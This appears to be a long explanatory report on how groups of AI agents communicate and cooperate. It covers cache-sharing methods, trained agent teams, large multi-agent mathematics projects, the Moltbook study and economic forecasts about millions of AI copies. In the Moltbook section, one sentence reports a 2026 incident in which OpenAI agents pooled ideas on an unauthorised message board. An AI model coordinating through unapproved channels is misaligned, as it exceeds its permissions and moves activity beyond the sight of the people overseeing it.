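The first test used questions that the receiver couldn't answer alone. The sender saw four made-up facts linking names to code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. Given the sender's cache for the same question, LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. Given a cache with no relevant facts, it scored about 24%, roughly what guessing among four names would give. Given the cache for a different question, it usually gave the answer those facts suggested, which shows that the receiver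 was using the information in the cache.

On ordinary tests, receiving a cache from another agent helped, but it hardly mattered whether the cache came from the same problem. LatentMAS scored 93.7% on school maths both with the matching cache and with one from a different problem. On medical questions, it scored 75.2% with the matching cache and 74.8% with a mismatched one, but replacing every number in the cache with zero lowered the score by 14.7 points.

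This weakens the evidence that latent teams succeed on such tests by sharing ideas. The channel can still be useful, since it worked perfectly when one agent knew something the other didn't. But the receiver also answered at least 98% of these questions correctly when Cheng and colleagues put the facts in its prompt as text, so a richer channel could improve little or nothing when the agents only had to share a few short facts.

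Other channels lost much more. KVComm, which sends the cache from only some of the layers, scored about 32% on the made-up facts with the right cache and 23% with the wrong one. The released version of Cache-to-Cache scored about 23% with either cache. Cache-to-Cache was built for two models that have both read the question, and it apparently can't replace reading it.

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a cache the receiver needs, using two copies of a model with 288 groups of cache entries. When the receiver was also given the maths problem, it was 88% accurate with ten groups and 92% with all of them. Without the problem, it did badly even with 150 groups.

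They then trained translators to reproduce the whole cache that the receiver would have built. In one test, two agents each read a document before anyone had asked a question. A third agent, which used a different model, then received their translated caches, some documents of its own and a question about all the documents. In one configuration, its answers matched the expected wording 56% of the time, compared with 36% for a single agent that used the same model as the third and could read every document.

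In this experiment, the group outperformed a single agent with the same information, but the two senders used a larger model than the single agent did, and Chen and colleagues had trained the translators on this task. The single agent apparently had no such training. A fair test would give the single agent the larger model and the same training.

### When the whole message is too long

Sending everything creates the same problem as the 2,000 emails waiting after a holiday. With Qwen 3 8B, a cache takes up 144 kibibytes per token, so three agents that have each read 40,000 tokens hold nearly 18 gigabytes between them. Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*, point out that the receiver would have to hold all of it even if sending it were free. If agent i has read Hᵢ tokens and then done Gᵢ steps of thinking, a receiver whose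 own prompt has H tokens needs room for

H + (H₁ + G₁) + (H₂ + G₂) + … + (Hₘ + Gₘ)

tokens or steps. The agents had divided the reading because it was too much for one of them, and sending full caches gives it all back to one of them. In the experiments with Qwen 3 8B, this never left the receiver enough room to write an answer.

CacheBack therefore has the receiver send its question, such as one about the highest points in the five largest US states, to the other agents. Each agent measures which parts of what it has read draw attention from the words of the question, and sends back only those parts. The method gives extra weight to a passage that is very relevant to a few words of the question, because averaging over the whole question could hide it.

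On 50 questions of this kind, sending a quarter of the material gave fully correct answers 55% of the time, in a median of 192 seconds. Text reports written in response to the same question gave 41% in 612 seconds. Even when CacheBack removed 94% of the material, it was faster and more accurate than text from the same model in every model family that Rossi and colleagues tested.

This works because the receiver knows what to ask for. An agent that doesn't suspect a colleague has found something important has no reason to ask about it. Sending full caches, if there is room for them, avoids that problem because the sender doesn't have to judge which facts matter. In a hidden profile, every fact would reach the receiver, who would still have to weigh them correctly.

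### Sharing what copies have learned

Copies of a model can also share what they learn by sharing changes to their weights, the numbers that set the strength of a model's internal connections and store its knowledge. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that this gives digital minds a huge advantage. Thousands of copies can each study different data and then average the resulting changes to their weights, while people have to teach each other slowly.

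Suppose two copies both have a connection with a strength of 0.50. After reading different books, one wants to change it to 0.54 and the other to 0.48, so both set it to 0.51. In general, if copy i calculates a change gᵢ, every copy updates its weights from w to

w + (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

If the copies do this after every step and their batches of data are the same size, they learn exactly what one model would have learned from all n batches together. Developers already use this method to train large models on many chips at once.

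In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they share their weights. A sentence holds only about 100 bits, according to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a set of notes on one of his talks. By that measure, one exchange of weights carries as many bits as ten billion sentences. But a message can be much larger than the amount it teaches. A copy that has just read a one-megabyte book can't have learned more than 8 million bits from it, however many connections it adjusts.

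Sharing weights combines what the copies have learned, but each copy still has its own instructions and its own notes on the current job. It has no information about the others' jobs until someone turns them into training data. The copies also have to start with the same weights and average them often. If they train separately for too long, the same connection may come to mean different things in different copies, and averaging can then damage what they have learned. A discovery made by only one copy in a thousand also counts for only a thousandth of the average.

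A group that shared weights perfectly would still at best match an individual with equal resources, because its training would be identical to that of one model with all the data. Its practical advantage is that many copies can gather experience at once. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (Schmid, 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor keeps training its model on its interactions with customers. One customer's session can therefore improve the model for everyone, but every copy also picks up the same mistakes.

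Models with different weights can learn from each other's attempts at problems. In *SAPO, Efficient LM Post-Training with Collective RL*, each computer trained its own model and sent that model's attempts to the others. Gensyn, which developed the method, reports that models sharing their attempts earned about 94% more total reward during training than models trained alone. A model that merely learns sooner also earns more total reward, so this figure doesn't show that the sharing models ended up much better.

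### Training agents to cooperate

Most of the teams in these experiments used models not trained to work in a team. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that developers would stop writing fixed roles for agents and instead train them to decide how many helpers to start, how to divide the work and how to resolve conflicts. Some developers have begun to do this. Schmid reports that Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train its model Kimi K2.5 to split tasks among parallel helpers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward.

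If training raised a team's success rate on a task from 10% to 80%, this would show that training can improve a team, but not that the team does better than an agent working alone. To test that, researchers would need to compare the team with single agents given the same amount of training and the same number of tokens.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, made such a comparison in one of their two tasks. Their teams consisted of copies of one small model, with no leader, no roles and no fixed order of speaking. An agent could send a message or read its messages whenever it chose. All the members received the same reward,

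R = S × (1 − 0.25u)

where S is 1 if any agent solved the problem and 0 otherwise, and u is the share of the team's token allowance that it used. A team that succeeded with half its allowance earned 0.875. Any success was worth at least 0.75, so agents could never gain by saving tokens and failing. Eight teams tried each problem, and training reinforced everything that members of the better teams had written, including their messages.

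In the first task, each of four agents had one number, and the team had to list all four in order. Trained teams succeeded 93% of the time. Teams that had only learned to imitate successful teams succeeded 35% of the time. Teams whose members were rewarded only for their own correct lists succeeded 13% of the time, because sending a number helped the others but not the sender. Many of these agents learned to wait for the others' numbers and never sent their own.

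The agents with a shared reward learned a simple routine without examples of successful teamwork. By the end of training, every agent sent its number to each teammate exactly once in about 80% of teams. The routine still worked fairly well with eight agents but broke down with 16. If each message has a 95% chance of being sent, read and recorded correctly, an agent has an 86% chance of getting all the numbers in a team of four, but only 46% in a team of 16. Larger teams therefore need more reliable members. A single agent with all the numbers would find the task easy at any of these sizes, so the task measures communication but no other benefit of working as a group.

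In the second task, agents searched for the exit of a maze with 391 rooms. Any of them could find it alone, but a full search could take 780 moves, usually more than a single agent was allowed. Agents that couldn't talk tended to start with the same door. Trained agents claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished, which cut repeated exploration by nearly half. Teams of six succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than six agents that had trained and searched separately. With four agents, the advantage was not statistically significant, and with the largest teams both methods almost always succeeded.

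Jha and colleagues gave the separate agents the same amount of training and the same number of tokens each, so the advantage must come from learning to work together. The agents didn't need a shared reward this time. Those rewarded only for their own success did about as well, because in a maze every report helps its readers and barely disadvantages the sender.

Jha and colleagues didn't compare the six separate agents with the best single agent possible using the same total number of tokens. Each of the six had 8,192 tokens and no way of knowing where the others had been. One agent with all 49,152 tokens could remember every room it had visited and wouldn't need to send messages, though it would take longer to find the exit. The results also come from two simple tasks, very small models and one training run for each method. Even after training, some agents gave a wrong answer when they had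 all the information, or searched a branch that a teammate had already reported as finished.

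## Observations of large AI collectives at work

Few of the teams in these experiments had more than a few dozen members, and most worked on problems that someone could already solve. Companies have since put much larger groups to work on problems that nobody had solved. The companies wanted results rather than controlled comparisons, so these cases are better evidence of what groups of agents can do than of why they can do it.

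### The Navier–Stokes proof

The largest of these groups is the one in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September. Thousands of agents settled a question about fluids that had been open for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a moving fluid. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

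∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made these equations the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The problem is whether motion that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, which here means that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. Proving any one of four statements wins the prize. According to A and B, the motion always stays smooth if there is no outside force. According to C and D, it can break down under some smooth force. A and C are about a fluid that fills infinite space, and B and D are about one whose motion repeats in every direction.

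OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up until it breaks down. The proof doesn't settle A or B, because it depends on the force.

Unlimited speed doesn't require unlimited energy. Suppose a spinning region halves in length, width and height each time its speed doubles. Its energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, so the energy halves at each stage (1/8 × 4 = 1/2). If each stage also takes a quarter as long as the last, infinitely many stages take only a third longer than the first stage alone. The real vortex is more complicated, since it also becomes long and thin. The hard part was to make the fluid break down through its own motion, without imposing an infinite force.

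OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones and some easier problems. They divided the agents into groups of various sizes. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups were asked to prove statement A or B, and others C or D. This kept the whole effort from being spent on a false statement, which no number of agents could prove.

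One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on them for about 50 hours and found a singularity that needs no outside force. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on.

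The researchers also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that solved the problem had received such prompts and had about 10,000 agents running at once.

Keeping the groups apart at first might have prevented the early convergence that Bakker saw among coding agents. But a good idea could reach another group only if Codex recognised it as useful, and OpenAI didn't test any other arrangement.

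The agents finished about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

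The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and he complained that OpenAI began its work after hearing of their progress. Willison quotes him as saying that he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts the pair had put into Codex and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

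### How much the agents told each other

The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens, or roughly 36,000 words, for every message they sent (130 billion tokens divided by 2.7 million messages). Messages would make up about 0.4% of everything the agents wrote if they averaged 200 tokens, and about 4% if they averaged 2,000.

This is far from perfect communication. If the successful group wrote all 130 billion tokens, its members wrote an average of 13 million each. To know everything the others had written, each agent would have had to read 10,000 times as much as it wrote. Even to read only the messages, at 200 tokens each, it would have had to read 540 million tokens, about 40 times as much as it wrote. The agents therefore almost certainly worked with a small part of what the group knew.

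The ratio doesn't show how much the agents lost by saying so little. An agent that uses 48,000 tokens on an idea that fails may need only one sentence to warn the others, much as Groves and Radner's factory managers needed to send only one number. OpenAI doesn't report how long the messages were, how many agents each one reached or how often agents used them. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the agents had little worth saying or kept useful ideas to themselves.

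On all the other problems combined, the agents wrote 170 billion tokens and sent 2.2 million messages, or about 77,000 tokens per message. So the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent more messages for the amount they wrote. This may have helped, but they also had the Euler solution, and a group that is making progress may have more to report.

### What the run leaves open

If the successful group wrote all the run's tokens and worked for the full 88 hours, each member wrote about 41 tokens a second, and one agent working at that speed would need a century to write as many. The group may have reached its full size only after the Euler result, with about 38 hours left, in which case each member wrote about 95 tokens a second and a single agent would need 43 years. The run is therefore good evidence that a large group can finish within days a job that would take one agent decades. But OpenAI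 didn't report what a single agent could do with the same number of tokens, so there is no evidence from the run that the group used its tokens better than one agent would have.

A more practical comparison would be 10,000 agents that couldn't send messages. By the search formula, if each had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the proof, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. Anthropic's 45-agent search for software flaws had separate agents to compare with, but the Navier–Stokes run had no comparison of either kind, so it doesn't even show that the group could do something its best member could not.

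The model may account for most of the success. OpenAI describes the new model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It was still in training when the agents started, and OpenAI switched them to a better version partway through. That version might have succeeded with far fewer agents, while an older model might have failed even with ten times as many. The Euler result suggests that 100 agents were already enough for a very hard problem.

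People at OpenAI also directed much of the work. They chose the problems, assigned the versions, noticed that the Euler result mattered, moved agents to Navier–Stokes and decided when the groups should share their insights. In doing so, they handled one of the harder jobs in a large organisation, working out which problem is worth everyone's attention.

Some of the most important ideas also came from outside the group. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents relied heavily on the work of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to combine infinitely many layers of smooth flow into a flow with a singularity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so their result didn't qualify for the prize. The remaining step was to keep the combined force smooth.

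The case is most relevant to comparing the group with existing minds, since no person or earlier AI system had proved this result. But solving one problem in one field doesn't make the group a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and a single copy of this model may already have been superhuman at mathematics.

A large group of agents isn't enough to guarantee a solution. OpenAI's agents tried all the open Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and solved only Navier–Stokes. They might have done better on the others if OpenAI hadn't moved many agents off them.

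### Other results, from smaller or unknown numbers of agents

The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic described an attempt to prove it with an unreleased version of Claude. An employee who wasn't a mathematician set the task and left the mathematics to the model. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. In a second session, it coordinated about 60 subagents (agents that a lead agent starts and directs) for a day and a half. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

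Anthropic also published a rough division of labour. Two subagents developed the key mathematical ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, and 13 checked the results. The 30 failed attempts may still have been worth making, because nobody could have known in advance which agents would succeed. The contributions from 13 subagents to the successful pair suggest that communication helped, though we can't tell whether the pair would have succeeded without them.

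The two sessions used 31 million output tokens in total, about one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total. The employee mostly encouraged Claude, for example by telling it to keep going. The subagents reviewed the proof, looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers to see whether the result was new, and proved it again from scratch. Copies of one model can all miss the same error, so the Lean version of the proof, which Claude also produced, is a better guarantee than any number of such reviews.

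Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many agents it took to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, endorsed it the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes a partnership between one mathematician and Claude. He says he guided the search to a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude then went far ahead of him. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, less than six weeks before he and Claude completed the proof. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, but each could build on the other's published work.

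Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge didn't disclose how much computing he used. "Claude" could mean one agent in a long conversation or thousands working in parallel. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the formal proof is roughly 17 million lines of code, so writing it out probably took many agents, even if finding it did not.

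The same uncertainty applies to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Anthropic released a counterexample on 2 December 2026. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed that the formal proof passes three separate checking programs. Anthropic credits an internal Claude research model and says its researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. But one model can run as any number of agents, so we can't tell from this credit whether a group did the work.

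These results make it hard to argue that discoveries of this kind need 10,000 agents. They don't show that one agent is enough either.

### A proof that agents could divide

Communication is easier to study in another Anthropic project, because its agents coordinated through a shared record. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents set out to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had put the whole proof into a form that a computer could check.

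The agents used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. It keeps a graph that links each mathematical theorem to the statements its proof depends on. Anthropic says that agents consulted the graph to decide what to prove next. This let them work in parallel and helped them when they lost track of earlier work. Each statement had a plain-language description, so an agent could search for a theorem it needed instead of proving it again.

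The project took 11 days. DAPLab (2026) reports that it required 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. On average, the team proved a theorem about every 32 seconds. People occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, but Anthropic says the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem.

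The shared graph solved several communication problems. There were about 440 lines of code for every theorem, but an agent needed only a theorem's statement to use it. The agent didn't have to trust whichever agent had proved the theorem, because Lean had checked the proof. A mistake in one attempt couldn't spread to later theorems the way one wrong line ruined Ought's longest relay. The main remaining danger was a correct proof of the wrong statement, so the agents also checked one another's statements.

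At least in terms of trust, this is about as close to perfect communication as any real group has come. It works because mathematics has an exact language and a reliable checker, and few other fields have either. The project tested organisation more than discovery, since mathematicians already knew how to prove the theorem. The agents still had to find thousands of intermediate steps themselves, so the project was a much harder test than the Towers of Hanoi.

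### Research teams for everyday questions

Most groups of agents do more ordinary work, such as searching the web. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 system in which a lead agent plans the research, gives parts of it to subagents and combines their findings. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal test. One task was to find every board member of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. The team divided the companies among its subagents and succeeded, while the single agent searched for them one by one and failed.

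The team outperformed the single agent, but it also used more tokens. Anthropic found that single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Together, the number of tokens, the number of tool calls and the choice of model explained 95%.

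The 80% figure and the 90.2% gain came from different tests, so they don't show that extra tokens caused 80% of the team's advantage. But Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. This is consistent with Google Research's budget-matched experiments, in which centralised teams gained almost nothing at finding information on websites.

Dividing the work lets agents keep more text in context at once, which a bigger budget doesn't automatically allow. The lead agent can hold about 200,000 tokens before the system starts cutting text. If five subagents have the same limit, the team can hold 1.2 million tokens, and the lead needs to read only the subagents' summaries. A single agent with the same total budget would have to keep summarising or discarding what it had read, unless it started copies of itself to do the reading, which would make it a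 team.

The system worked even though its members could communicate very little. Subagents couldn't exchange messages, and the lead couldn't redirect them while they worked or continue until the slowest member of each batch had finished. The results therefore depended heavily on the initial instructions. When an early version of the lead gave only a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Other early versions started 50 subagents for a simple question.

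Anthropic dealt with this by telling the lead agent how much effort to give different questions: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. It also warned that teams were a poor fit for jobs with many dependencies between agents, including most coding. Performance improved more from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than from doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

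The Kimi models of Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, design their own teams of agents. According to Moonshot AI, the idea came from an employee who was writing a program to gather news about stocks and realised at line 100 that she was designing such a team by hand. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, could run up to 100 subagents at a time, and K2.6, released in April, up to 300. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* reports that a swarm is about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, with no roles or plans written in advance.

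A 4.5-fold speedup is useful but small relative to the number of agents. By Amdahl's law, 100 or 300 agents would achieve this speedup if about 22% of the work had to be done one step at a time. The swarm may also use far fewer agents than its maximum on a typical task. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares models as coordinators by measuring how many subagents they keep running at once and how much time this saves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Extra subagents save no time if they wait for each other or repeat the same work.

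The swarm improved accuracy less than speed. The Decoder reports that K2.6 alone scored 83.2% on BrowseComp, and AI Agent Knowledge Base reports 86.3% with a swarm, so the swarm failed on about a fifth fewer questions. Even this difference may not come from teamwork, since a swarm can easily use many more tokens than one agent.

### Two million agents without a common task

Someone had organised each of these groups to do a job. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had no organiser and no assigned job. Its more than two million agents browsed, posted and replied to each other as they chose. Li and colleagues used it in their *Superminds Test* to study whether collective intelligence would appear without any organisation.

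They posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, under accounts that looked like those of ordinary agents. They then compared the replies with the answers of two leading models that many Moltbook agents used:

| | All 2,158 questions | The 35 questions that got a reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15.7% | 20.0% |
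| At least one correct reply on Moltbook | 0.19% | 11.4% |
| Correct answer from the Moltbook discussion as a whole | 0.14% | 8.6% |

Moltbook did badly mainly because 98.4% of the questions got no reply. Of the other 35, four got at least one correct reply, while GPT-5.2 answered five correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven. The gap is small, and the counts are too low to show that the agents who replied were worse than single models. The discussions added nothing, since none did better than its best single reply.

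Most replies didn't try to solve the problem. Li and colleagues classed 76.5% of them as superficial or irrelevant, and only 3.6% contained correct reasoning. They also removed the replies that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models as possible hints. Three models did better with the hints, five did worse and one stayed the same.

The agents did little better on much easier tasks. In one, the researchers posted 103 school maths problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments, so an agent had to combine them. Ninety-three of the problems got no reply. On the other ten, 12 replies attempted a solution and 11 were right. The agents could combine information from several sources, but they rarely did.

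In the simplest task, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 such threads, 35 got no replies. The other 15 got 17 replies in total, six of which continued the count correctly. Agents also interacted little across the platform as a whole. Popular posts attracted more replies, but agents almost never replied to those replies, so they rarely built on one another's ideas.

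Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't produce collective intelligence. Their evidence supports this, and Moltbook fails even the easiest test for a group, which is to beat its own best member. The evidence is much weaker on what two million agents could do with a common goal, because the researchers told the single models to answer every question, while an agent that came across one on Moltbook had no particular reason to help. Agents with a reason to cooperate can behave very differently. In a 2026 security incident, OpenAI agents pooled ideas on an unauthorised message board, and this made them more capable, according to Anderson in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

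## Forecasts: what millions of AI copies would add

Moltbook's two million agents had no common goal. Forecasters usually imagine a more organised population, such as millions of copies of a very capable model working for one company. The largest group known to have worked on a single problem had about 10,000 members, so forecasters have to extrapolate from smaller groups and from the history of human research.

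### A country of geniuses

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies could do separate jobs or collaborate as people do. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

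Such a country might well outperform every existing mind. But each of its members would already be superhuman, so it wouldn't be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and its success wouldn't show how much of it came from having many copies. Amodei also expected far less than a millionfold speedup, partly because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. He guessed that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speedup.

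Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) that most people think too much about how smart each model will be and overlook the advantages of being digital. A company can copy, merge and modify AIs much faster than it can train people.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a company run by "mega-Sundar", an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Specialised copies do the first round of thinking, and mega-Sundar checks and refines it. Patel expects the biggest change to come from merging what the copies have learned, which would let the company learn each thing only once. People spend years or decades learning what others already know, and Patel suggests this may be why top achievers in many fields are getting older.

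Commenters on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* disagreed about whether this would work. One doubted that a billion copies of GPT-5 would form a single coherent superintelligence. The commenter sometimes couldn't understand their own code the morning after writing it, and expected copies of a model to have the same trouble with each other's work. Another pointed out that developers already combine learning from thousands of chips when they train a large model. But the weights on those chips are kept synchronized throughout training, whereas the weights of Patel's specialists would diverge as they learned different things.

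Tomašev and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent alone. Some agents might work together like the staff of a firm, while others might only trade with each other, as in financial markets, where prices combine information that no single trader has. For some jobs, specialists may also be cheaper than one general model. To be generally intelligent, a patchwork would have to do more than any of its members, but it could match an ordinary person's range of abilities and still be far from superintelligent.

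Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika make a similar forecast in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026) by analogy with evolution. They expect the next jump in intelligence to be social because major evolutionary transitions, such as the one from single cells to many-celled organisms, were social. The network scientist Petter Holme is sceptical of this kind of argument, and notes in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) that groups can also be collectively stupid. Neither argument helps estimate how much a millionth agent would add.

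### What a million researchers are worth

Economists have a formula that does. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace it to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × N^λ

Here A is the level of technology, N is the number of researchers (or another measure of research effort) and θ is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes.

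The table shows how many times as fast a group of N equally good researchers would make progress as one of them alone:

| Researchers | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 126 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | about 250 | about 16,000 | 1 million |

The right-hand column also shows what one researcher could do at N times the speed, if nothing else slowed the researcher down. On the equal-resources reading, a million copies would achieve 0.025% of what a single mind with their combined speed could if λ is 0.4, and 1.6% if λ is 0.7.

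The gain also depends on how many researchers there are to begin with. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thinks the number of top human researchers behind today's biggest AI advances may be only in the "double digits", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. If there are 50 and a company replaces them with a million AIs of the same quality, it would have 20,000 times as many researchers. Progress would then be about 50 times as fast with a λ of 0.4 and about 1,000 times as fast with a λ of 0.7.

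### Why the history of research doesn't settle λ

The simplest method of estimation compares how fast technology and research effort have grown. If technology grows at a steady rate, then N^λ must be rising just fast enough to cancel the fall in A^(−β). This means that

growth rate of A / growth rate of N = λ / β

A long period of steady growth can be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β, but not λ itself. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ was 1 and estimated a β of 3.1 for the whole US economy from 1930 to 2015. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4 and a β of 2.4. The ratios are 0.32 and 0.31, so both versions fit the same history. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a millionfold, the first version would predict an immediate millionfold speedup and the second a speedup of about 32,000 times.

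To estimate λ separately, economists need data in which research effort and technology did not simply grow together. They can then take logarithms of the formula, which turns it into a sum, and fit it by linear regression. Erdil and colleagues describe a 2020 analysis by Sequeira and Neves that combined many such estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort.

The data are poor, however. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because they couldn't count all the research that had contributed, from electric generators to LEDs. Patents are a common measure of new ideas, but their number also changes when patent law does. Erdil and colleagues found that in many cases no measure of research effort significantly improved the formula's fit, so they couldn't even rule out a λ of zero. Nobody thinks researchers contribute nothing, so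 this result mainly reflects the poor data.

λ may also change with the size of the group. With a λ of 0.4, going from 100 researchers to 1,000 makes progress 2.5 times as fast, which is believable. The same λ implies that 1,000 researchers achieve only as much as one of them working at 16 times normal speed, which is harder to believe. If λ is higher in small groups and lower in large ones, a value from groups of ordinary size would be too high for a million copies.

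### Why copies might do better or worse than people

A company that hires more people usually has to accept less talented ones, which may explain some of the diminishing returns in human research. Copies of an AI avoid this problem because they are equally capable. In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, one participant imagined cloning a good engineer called Ava and argued that each clone would add about as much as the last. Another agreed about the first few clones but expected diminishing returns after that.

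Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives other reasons for optimism in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). New copies can start with everything their colleagues know, can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and wouldn't be tempted to leave and found a competitor. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, Trammell adds that developers can build bigger minds as well as more of them. One mind four times as large wouldn't have to divide the project among four workers who each only vaguely understand their place in it, though this would be an advantage of replacing a group with an individual.

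However, copies tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but today's AI teams are much less varied.

AI researchers also compete with their own experiments for chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that when computation is scarce, a company should run no AI researchers at all unless their ideas are better than those of its best human, because the chips would otherwise be more useful for testing ideas people already have. By this argument, a million copies of an average researcher could be worth less than one excellent researcher.

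### A limit that more copies can't raise

Trammell's main objection is that the formula, with any λ above zero, lets enough researchers make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them, test them and then build on the results. Because of this critical path, the speed of progress can't keep rising as N^λ forever.

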